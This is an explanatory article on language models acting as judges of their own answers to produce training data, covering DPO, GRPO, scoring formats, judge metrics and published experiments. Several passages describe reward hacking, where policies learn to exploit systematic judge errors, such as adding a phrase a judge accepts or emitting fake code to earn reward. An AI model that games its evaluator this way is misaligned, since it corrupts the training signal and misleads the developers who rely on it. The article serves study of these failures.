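# Language models as judges of their own training targets: reliability, position and length biases, tournaments and failure modes

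## How a model's own judgement becomes training data

Large language models first learn to predict the next word over a huge body of text. Post-training then uses worked examples, preferences or scores to steer them towards better answers. Human annotators can supply this post-training data, but a model can also produce its own by writing several answers to a prompt, judging them and training on the ones it picks. The model that writes the answers is the *policy*, and a language model that scores or compares answers is a *judge*. A judge that is the policy itself, or an earlier copy of it, is a *self-judge*.

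Suppose a prompt asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:25. Sampling from the policy four times, with some randomness in the choice of words, gives four *candidates*. Candidate A contains only the answer, "2 hours 35 minutes". Candidate B counts ten minutes to 15:00, adds two hours and 25 minutes, and gets the same answer. Candidate C shows its working neatly but treats the times as decimals, subtracting 14.50 from 17.25 to get 2.75, and gives the answer as 2 hours 45 minutes. Candidate D gives 3 hours 25 minutes with no working.

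The same model then acts as a judge, using a different instruction to score each candidate out of five. Suppose it gives A a 3, B a 5, C a 4 and D a 1. A selection rule turns these scores into a *training target*, the answer the model should learn to produce, which here is B. Updating the model's weights makes answers like B more probable, and the loop can start again with a new prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes most self-improvement algorithms as this sequence of generation, verification and update. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used four candidates per prompt and scores from 0 to 5, averaged over three readings.

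Nothing in the loop checks the arithmetic, so if the judge had ranked C first, the update would have gone ahead in the same way.

### Three uses for a verdict

The simplest use of the judge's choice is to fine-tune on the winner. The policy trains on B as though a person had written it, and the other three candidates go unused. Keeping only the judge's top-rated answer out of N is called *best-of-N selection*; a common variant keeps every candidate above a threshold score. Both methods leave out examples of what to avoid, which may make training less effective. Yuan and colleagues added 11,254 answers with a perfect self-score to the fine-tuning data of a Llama 2 70B model and found no improvement, while training on pairs of better and worse answers did help.

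A *preference pair* keeps a loser as well, in this case B as the chosen answer and D as the rejected one. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a replacement for a separately trained reward model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)\right], \qquad \rho_w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

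where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy in training gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy, the reference policy (which has nothing to do with a reference answer, below). Each $\rho$ is therefore the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may drift from the frozen copy.

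The loss falls when the policy has raised B's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by a larger factor than D's. At the start the two models are identical, so the difference between the answers' log-ratios is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling B's probability and halving D's lowers the loss to 0.626. The loss depends only on this difference, so it also falls if both answers become less likely, provided D's probability shrinks by a larger factor. The judge's scores do not appear in the loss, so it treats a pair scored 5 and 1 the same as a pair scored 4 and 3.

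Rafailov and colleagues also show that each pair carries a weight, which grows the more the policy's current ordering contradicts the label. They found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But when a model judges its own outputs, the weighting can amplify the judge's mistakes. If the judge has wrongly preferred C to A, and training on other prompts has since moved the policy towards A, the mislabelled pair contradicts the policy and so gets more weight than a correctly labelled pair would.

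In reinforcement learning, the third use, the verdict serves directly as a reward. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes each candidate's reward, subtracts the mean reward of all candidates for the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes for or against that candidate. With true rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 for A to D, the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If a yes-or-no judge accepts C by mistake, the rewards become 1, 1, 1, 0 and the advantages become +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73. The update now pushes for C instead of against it, and pushes less strongly for A and B. If the judge gives all four the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

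When a model judges its own outputs, the judge can be either a frozen copy of the model or the current policy, which changes during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, had a frozen copy of the initial policy decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met written criteria, reasoning that a fixed judge gives a stable signal. A baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) works similarly, giving a reward of 1 when a frozen Qwen3.5-9B answers "Yes". In *AudioRSI* (2026), the current policy compares each of its candidate answers with the others for the same prompt, and the average result is combined with a separate reward for a correct final answer. With either kind of judge, standard set-ups discard the candidates after each round of updates, as *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*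 (2026) points out. A developer who suspects bad verdicts may then have only the changed weights to examine, whereas DPO would have left a file of preference pairs.

### What the judge gets to see

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the three judging formats still in use, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives prompt templates for them. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) has a compact notation for the formats, with J for the judge and its inputs other than the prompt in brackets.

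In *pointwise scoring*, J(a), the judge scores one candidate on its own, using only the instructions and whatever the model has learned about good answers. Candidate C looks respectable when read alone because it shows its working and ends on a plausible figure.

In *pairwise comparison*, J(a, b), the judge sees two candidates and names the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Seeing B and C side by side shows the judge that they disagree by ten minutes, so at least one must be wrong. But the verdict is only relative, so the winner of C against D is still a wrong answer. Pairwise comparison also requires more judgements, because four candidates make six pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Zheng and colleagues weigh this against the weakness of pointwise scores, which can miss subtle differences and are likely to fluctuate more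 when the judge model changes.

When judging with a *reference answer*, J(a, r), the judge is given an outside answer (from a person, a dataset or a stronger model) that the developer treats as correct. It no longer has to work out the journey time, only check whether the candidate's figure matches. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of other models' answers to ten mathematics questions, swapping the answer order. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. The test was tiny and the model has long been superseded, but the drop is large. A reference also adds a second source of error, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes faulty comparisons from wrong references.

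### Why do it, and what it assumes

The most obvious reason to use a model's own judgement as training data is cost. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Song and colleagues add that a stronger model could label the answers instead, but a developer whose model is at the frontier has no stronger model to use.

The second motive is that the answers come from the policy's own distribution. A preference between two answers that the policy would never write gives little information about how to choose between those it would, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend keeping the reference policy close to whatever model produced the pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers some support. Its Llama-2-7B model, which judged fresh samples during training, won 44.9% of GPT-4-graded comparisons against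 a fixed opponent, compared with 35.1% for DPO on a ready-made dataset. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model also used fresh samples but won only 33.5%, so fresh samples alone cannot explain the gain.

All of this assumes that, as people usually put it, "the model judges better than it writes". *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states this in testable form. There is a positive *generation-verification gap* when the answer a verifier selects from several is right more often than a single sampled answer. The gap is positive for the train question if the judge picks B, because that judge is right every time and the policy is right half the time.

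Not every model has the gap. Song and colleagues measured it on school and competition mathematics, using the known answers as ground truth. For Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, it was zero or negative under nearly every way of asking for a verdict, although these models did solve some of the problems. Larger models mostly had a positive gap.

A model's reliability as its own judge also depends on what it is judging. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. All eight learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. After further training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but could still accept both the new one and the old. A model in that state will, when judging its own outputs, approve an answer that it no longer gives.

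A model that gets better at producing answers does not necessarily get better at judging them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and tested them as judges of another model's solutions. Judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 64.5% to 68.8% for the 7-billion one, but fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the 3-billion one.

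### Measuring the judge

*LUMOS* (2026) sorts a self-judge's yes-or-no verdicts into four outcomes: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted, and wrong answers rejected. *Judge accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the truth. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

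Accuracy is the least useful of these for training. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The measure that matters is TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains why. Right answers earn an average reward of TPR and wrong answers an average of FPR. Subtracting the group mean from both leaves the difference between them equal to J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the same number as the judge's distance from random guessing.

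J also makes the assumption about judging and writing more exact. If a share $p$ of the candidates is right, the share of right answers among those the judge accepts is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

which exceeds $p$ whenever TPR is greater than FPR. A rather poor judge can therefore still improve the data. There is a catch in how one measures it. A judge that accepts everything on easy prompts and rejects everything on hard ones will show a healthy J over a whole dataset, and yet it cannot tell A from C. Preference pairs and group advantages both need a judge that separates candidates for the *same* prompt.

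### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with the same error rate can produce very different models, because a policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on the prompt or the answer's text. A systematic error also depends on features of the prompt or answer, such as a keyword or layout.

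Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 500 right and 500 wrong, and a fifth of each group ends with "I have checked this." Two judges each accept 450 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, so both have a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 20% and a J of 0.7. The random judge's mistakes are unrelated to how an answer is worded. The systematic judge accepts all 200 answers with the phrase and, among the rest, 350 of the 400 right answers and none of the wrong ones. Suppose also that after each round of training the policy reproduces exactly the mix of answers that the judge accepted.

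| | Random judge: right answers | Random judge: FPR | Systematic judge: right answers | Systematic judge: answers with the phrase | Systematic judge: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| After round 1 | 82% | 20% | 82% | 36% | 100% |
| After round 2 | 95% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| After round 3 | 99% | 20% | 79% | 43% | 100% |

A perfect judge would have reached 100% accuracy in one round. The random judge gets nearly there in three, because its errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. The systematic judge looks just as good after the first round. But by then every remaining wrong answer contains the phrase, so the judge accepts all of them and accuracy starts to fall. If the rounds continue, the phrase spreads to every answer and accuracy gradually returns to the 50% it started from.

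Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check every answer. They used that program as the judge instead of a language model and planted faults in it, so they could track the true error rate at every step. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect. When the judge rejected correct answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. False positives did more harm. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned the reward, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

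"Certainly" preceded ordinary, mostly correct working, whereas "python" preceded imitation code followed by an arbitrary number instead of a computed result. The initial error rate did not predict the damage. In another run, the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and training stalled. When it accepted near misses on only one side, the initial false-positive rate was lower but the outcome was worse.

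Training can tolerate random errors in the reward, but not always. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on unit tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.851 as both error rates rose from 5% to 40%, in single runs. But Gupta and Joshi also report that a Llama-3.1-8B model collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, although J alone would predict slow learning at worst.

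A self-judge's errors are unlikely to be random, since the model grades its mistakes with the same weights that produced them. A policy that wrote candidate C because it treats clock times as decimals may well repeat the same subtraction when it checks C. In such a case there is no particular phrase the policy can exploit to get a high grade, and the harm seems to be gradual. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that used the model's own wrong answers as some or all of the reference answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks dropped by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

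## Scoring candidates one at a time

Pointwise scoring needs only one call to the judge per candidate, but candidates for the same prompt often get the same score, and the scores help training only if they differ.

### From a verdict to a number

The usual method is to give the judge a rubric, which describes what each score means, and ask it to write a number. This discards some information. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write. If the judge has to answer "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Is this answer correct?", a developer can read off the probabilities of the two verdict tokens instead of waiting for the verdict. *ReGround* (2026), which ranks passages of a paper by their relevance to a reviewer's comment, uses a score of this form:

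$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the judge puts 0.60 on "yes", 0.20 on "no" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75.

The same method works for a numerical rubric. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that in the train example, a score of 4 has a probability of 0.6 for both candidates B and C, and the remaining 0.4 falls on 5 for B and on 3 for C. The written scores tie at 4, but the probability-weighted means are 4.4 for B and 3.6 for C, so B wins.

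### Why scores tie

A five-point scale can distinguish only five levels of quality, and a policy's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so their scores can easily tie. Judges also give many scores near the top of the scale. When the developers of the research agent *QUEST* (2026) had a judge mark reports as failing, partly meeting or meeting each criterion, roughly half of the total scores were close to the maximum. They suspected that a judge tends to give high marks when it has nothing to compare a report against. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) has a self-judge compare answers in pairs because of this kind of saturation.

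A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties between written scores. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one labelled as better. On a nine-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same written score in 35% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 17%. On a 99-point scale, the rates were 24% for Llama-3.1-8B and 20% for GPT-4o.

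The weighted mean helped more. On pairs that tied on the nine-point scale, it favoured the better answer 69% of the time for Llama and 72% for GPT-4o. Overall accuracy, counting a tie as half a point, rose from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. These figures come from judges that gave a score straight away. When Llama first wrote a short explanation, its probabilities bunched around one number and the accuracy of the mean fell to 72.7%. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for building preference data, reports that the mean also helped a larger, newer judge, raising Qwen3-235B-A22B's score on a successor benchmark from 0.698 to 0.744.

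Ties also make a judge contradict itself. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers out of five and compare the same answers in pairs. The scores and pairwise verdicts conflicted in 23.3% of cases, where a tie in one and a preference in the other counted as a conflict. Using weighted means on a finer scale and a better way of combining pairwise verdicts reduced this to 14.9%.

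### Agreement overall and within a prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference ratings over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a judge that passes this check can also pick the best of four candidates. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each prompt, Llama-3.3-70B wrote three candidates, one of them under different instructions, and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fourth. GPT-5, an outside judge, scored each candidate from 0 to 100. Landesberg accepted the reference score that came with the released data as the ground truth.

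The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. To see how both can be true, split the judge's score $S$ and the reference score $O$ for candidate $i$ on prompt $x$ into the prompt's average and the candidate's deviation from it:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

The deviations add up to zero within each prompt, so they have no covariance with the averages and the cross terms vanish:

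$$\text{Cov}(S,O) = \text{Cov}(\mu^S,\mu^O) + \text{Cov}(\varepsilon^S,\varepsilon^O)$$

Dividing by the standard deviations of $S$ and $O$ gives the overall correlation as a weighted sum:

$$r = \sqrt{b_S b_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{w_S w_O}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b$ is the share of variance that lies between prompts and $w$ is the share within them. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the reference scores lay between prompts. The weight on $r_{\text{within}}$ is therefore about 0.22, and the judge's ability to tell candidates apart contributes about 0.06 of the 0.47. If that ability vanished and nothing else changed, the overall correlation would still be about 0.41. Most of the overall correlation reflects agreement that some prompts get worse answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

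A more useful measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's selection achieves:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{V_J - V_R}{V_B - V_R}$$

Here $V_J$ is the average reference score of the candidates the judge picks, $V_R$ is the average score of random picks, and $V_B$ is the average score of each prompt's best candidate.

Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425, so a perfect judge would gain 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same score, selection is random and recovers none of that gain. If it ties the best two for the top score, the expected quality is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. If it picks the second-best candidate outright, recovery is −27%, because a random choice finds the best answer a quarter of the time.

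GPT-5's recovery over the 5,000 prompts was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. It gave both candidates the same score in about 67% of pairs, and in 99% of prompts at least two candidates shared the top score. When the judge and the reference scores each favored one candidate in a pair, they agreed on the winner 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips lowers this to 55.2%.

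How often the judge gives similar answers the same few scores seems to matter more than how many distinct scores it uses, although Landesberg attributes much of the problem to the judge using only about 20. If GPT-5 had spread its scores evenly over 20 values, unrelated answers would have tied only about 5% of the time. In Landesberg's simulation, moving from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, though moving to five levels lowered it to 40.8%.

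Rescaling the scores cannot fix this, since any increasing function preserves their order and any ties. Averaging repeated scores can break ties. In a trial on 500 prompts, using five scores per candidate cut the share of prompts with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Stronger judges do much better. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69.4%. Llama-3.3-70B, which wrote most of the candidates and so comes closest to a self-judge, was the weakest of five judges, with a correlation of 0.23 and a recovery of 18.6%. In a pilot where all candidates came from one model, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 2.2% of the possible gain, but 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate.

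The choice of test candidates can hide these weaknesses. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt's candidates, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing between the original four answers.

### Would pairwise comparison do better?

GPT-5 could often detect differences between answers that its pointwise scores did not show. Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, then compared the verdicts with its separate scores for the same answers. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 saw both answers, it named a winner in nearly all of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

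This was a choice between two candidates, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflated the overall figure. In a stricter test, which picked one of four candidates by comparing all six pairs, pairwise comparison did worse than pointwise scoring. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery on 100 prompts was 12.3% with pairwise comparison and 26.2% with pointwise scores. GPT-5's recovery on 40 prompts was 68.6% with pairwise comparison and 79.8% with pointwise scores. Pairwise comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. These figures are imprecise because the samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery was nearly four times its figure on the full dataset, but they are a warning that success on isolated pairs does not guarantee a better choice among four.

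The better format may also depend on the size of the judge. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o scored 90.5% on RewardBench when it named the better answer and 88.0% with pointwise means. Llama-3.1-8B did better with pointwise means, scoring 79.3% compared with at best 74.2% when it named the better answer. Both models are old, but many self-judging experiments use models of Llama's size or smaller. Pointwise scoring also takes less compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge on the same hardware.

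### When the policy scores itself

Models can also score their own actions as they go. In *S3Gym* (2026), models played games and rated each move, with the game's reward as ground truth. The ratings matched the rewards fairly well in games such as Snake, Tetris and Minesweeper, partly because most moves in those games earn nothing, so a judge that always predicts zero looks accurate. The ratings were less reliable when the reward depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy.

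In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) used self-scores for training. They took questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had answered correctly eight times out of eight, so that it could learn nothing more from a correctness reward, and tested whether it could learn from differences in quality among the correct answers. The model compared its own eight answers in pairs, and each answer's score was the share of comparisons it won. They compared this with the same procedure using the much larger Qwen3-30B as judge, with random scores, and with "inverse entropy", which needs no judge and favours answers that the model being trained wrote with little uncertainty about each next token.

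On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the self-judge's ranking had an average correlation of −0.20 with the strong judge's, and the correlation was positive for only 27.9% of questions. Inverse entropy had an average correlation of 0.56. On chains of additions and subtractions, the self-judge's ranking correlated weakly with the strong judge's, at 0.15.

The negative correlation suggests that the self-judge tended to choose answers with features that the stronger model marked down. If it had chosen at random, or by the arbitrary order in which it saw the answers, the correlation would have been near zero.

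Hiss and colleagues trained on these scores in two ways. DPO used only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. σ-RRHF used the full ranking. It penalised the policy for giving a lower-ranked answer a higher probability per token than a higher-ranked one, and also trained it to imitate the top-ranked answer. The table shows the percentage of single attempts at test questions that were correct.

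| Source of scores | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, σ-RRHF | Sums, DPO | Sums, σ-RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | 69.3 | 55.4 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| Random | 67.7 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Inverse entropy | 71.2 | 70.5 | 13.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.5 | 70.3 | – | 19.7 |

Before training, the model scored 67.8 on GSM8K and 10.6 on the sums, which were harder than the ones used in training. Plain fine-tuning on the correct answers raised these scores to 68.1 and 14.6.

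With σ-RRHF, the self-judge lowered GSM8K accuracy by 12.4 points. Random scores lowered it by 3.3, so the method does some damage by itself, but most of the loss came from the self-judge's ranking. With DPO, the self-judge raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which could be chance given the 1,319 test questions; the study reports no confidence intervals. The DPO policy barely learned to separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may have limited the harm from the self-judge's ranking.

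On the sums, the self-judge's weakly positive ranking was enough for σ-RRHF to beat plain fine-tuning, but not for DPO to do so. DPO needed a very strong pull towards the original model to improve at all. With the common setting of $\beta = 0.1$, its accuracy fell to 5.1%, and it reached 13.6% only with $\beta = 5$. The self-judge was more useful when answers also differed in correctness. On hard sums, where the answer key determined which answers could be chosen and which rejected, letting the self-judge pick among them gave 34.9%, compared with 29.6% for a random pick.

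These results come from a small model without instruction tuning, so they may overstate the problem for more capable models that judge their own outputs. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy compared pairs of its own attempts at programming tasks during training. Its verdicts had a macro F1 of about 0.6 to 0.7 against those of Kimi K2.5, a stronger model, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing between two equally common verdicts gives 0.5. Later in training, agreement fell somewhat, but the policy kept improving.

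### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

A judge's verdict probability is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such a probability to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Their judge was a separate model, built on Qwen3.8-27B with an extra output layer trained for multiple-choice decisions. Without seeing the answer key, the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. They averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for the first.

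They then corrected the averaged probability $p$ with two constants, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \log \frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad a = 1.036,\; b = -0.556$$

This turns a probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. The function is increasing, so it cannot change which candidate ranks first, but it does change the gaps between their rewards. Those gaps mattered because Agnihotri and Kapoor used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

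They compared this reward with an answer key, random rewards, and ordinary verdict-token probabilities from the same 27-billion-parameter backbone, averaged and calibrated in the same way. After 100 training steps, they tested each policy on the 500 problems in MATH500.

| Reward | Accuracy | Lead of the decision judge, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 4.65 (p < 0.0001) |
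| Random | 72.8% | 4.00 (2.05 to 6.05) |
| Ordinary verdict probability | 75.5% | 1.30 (−0.50 to 3.10) |
| Decision judge | 76.8% | – |
| Answer key | 76.9% | −0.10 (−1.75 to 1.50) |

The difference from the answer key is not significant, and the interval makes a deficit of more than about two points unlikely. The lead over ordinary verdict probabilities is not significant either. The intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs, because each reward had only one run.

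The decision judge was better calibrated than ordinary verdict probabilities on the policy's own answers. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy) was 0.074, compared with 0.141. When only one of eight answers was right, it ranked that answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for ordinary verdict probabilities. But in 57% of groups the answers were all right or all wrong, so better ranking could not help.

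The two studies differ in too many ways to show that calibration fixes the failure Hiss and colleagues found. One judge was the 1.7-billion-parameter policy itself and ranked correct answers by quality, while the other was about fifteen times the size of its policy and checked correctness. Larger judges helped in both studies, and ordinary verdict probabilities from the 27-billion-parameter model already produced most of the gain on MATH500. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy.

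Their judge's calibration also failed to carry over to harder problems. In a second experiment, they trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong, and added partial credit for correct steps before the first error. The judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose 1.9 points over the untrained model (interval 0.2 to 3.8). It ended 1.2 points below the accuracy from training with the answer key, but that difference was not significant (interval −2.9 to 0.5). The average reward was 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, less than a third of the gap that the answer key provides.

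## Accepting a candidate because it matches the reference answer

With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether the candidate gives the same answer. In the train example, the reference is "2 hours 35 minutes". A program that compares text accepts candidate A, which consists of exactly those words, but would reject "155 minutes", even though a good judge accepts both.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) asked the judge to answer "true" or "false", a format that later studies adopted. Many systems call the judge only when a program cannot decide whether an answer is right. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first checks whether a search answer exactly matches one in a list of references, and a language model judges only the answers that don't match. *TinyV* (2025) introduced a small model for this role in mathematics, after finding that rule-based checkers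 reject right answers mainly because the answer or the reference contains ordinary language. According to Gupta and Joshi, the small model added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% longer. Rechecking rejected answers can recover right ones, but it can also cause wrong ones to be accepted.

Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers, and language models by accepting wrong ones. In one MATH-500 comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

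Later tests confirm Zheng and colleagues' finding with GPT-4 that a reference answer helps the judge. In *VerifyBench* (2025), withholding the reference lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 64.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90.0% to 74.0% for the larger Llama-4-Scout. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used 500 pairs built on factual questions with one correct answer each. A reference raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a right answer repeats the reference. The same study found that a reference can do harm where many different answers are acceptable.

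### Training on the model's own correct answers

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, built a training method on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference for every prompt. Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning, or S3FT, keeps the model's own wording wherever it can:

1. The model answers the prompt once.
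2. A judge or a simple program tests whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. If it is, the model's answer becomes the training target.
3. If it is not, the model sees the reference and writes it out in its own words.
4. The same test checks this paraphrase. If it passes, it becomes the target.
5. If the paraphrase fails too, the reference itself becomes the target.

The model then trains on one target per prompt, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

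Gupta and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on three tasks. For GSM8K, they compared the last number in the answer with the last number in the reference. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, they ran the code. For a reading-comprehension set based on Natural Questions (NQ), Mistral judged its own answers against the reference. Checks by hand found the GSM8K test about 96% accurate on 50 answers and Mistral's judgments 86% accurate on 200.

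The table compares S3FT with ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT, which trains on paraphrased references without first trying the model's own answers. The last three columns show the average score on four general benchmarks after training on each task.

| Method | GSM8K | MBPP | NQ | General, after GSM8K | General, after MBPP | General, after NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.3 | 22.2 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
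| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 32.8 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 61.9 | 58.8 |
| SDFT | 54.8 | 35.8 | 67.1 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 61.8 |
| S3FT | 56.9 | 39.4 | 67.1 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 62.1 |

S3FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on every task and lost roughly half as much general ability. The largest losses were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. After training on GSM8K, the TruthfulQA score fell from 59.6 to 48.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 53.7 with S3FT. Ordinary fine-tuning on NQ made the model worse at NQ itself.

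The lead over SDFT is less certain. On MBPP it is 18 of 500 test problems, and each figure comes from a single run. On NQ, Mistral also graded the finished models, so if it wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, training on such answers would raise the score without improving the model.

### Why the model's own wording changes it less

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the target. If the model currently gives a target token the probability $p_t$, and $z_t$ is the raw score behind that probability, the gradient of the loss is

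$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

A token that the model already expects with probability 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one with probability 0.10 gets a push of 0.90. The model's own answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so training on them changes the weights only a little. A person's wording contains more low-probability tokens, and each of them causes a larger change to weights that the model also uses for other tasks. *RAFT* (2026), a later method that also has the model rewrite references in its own style, gives the same explanation for forgetting.

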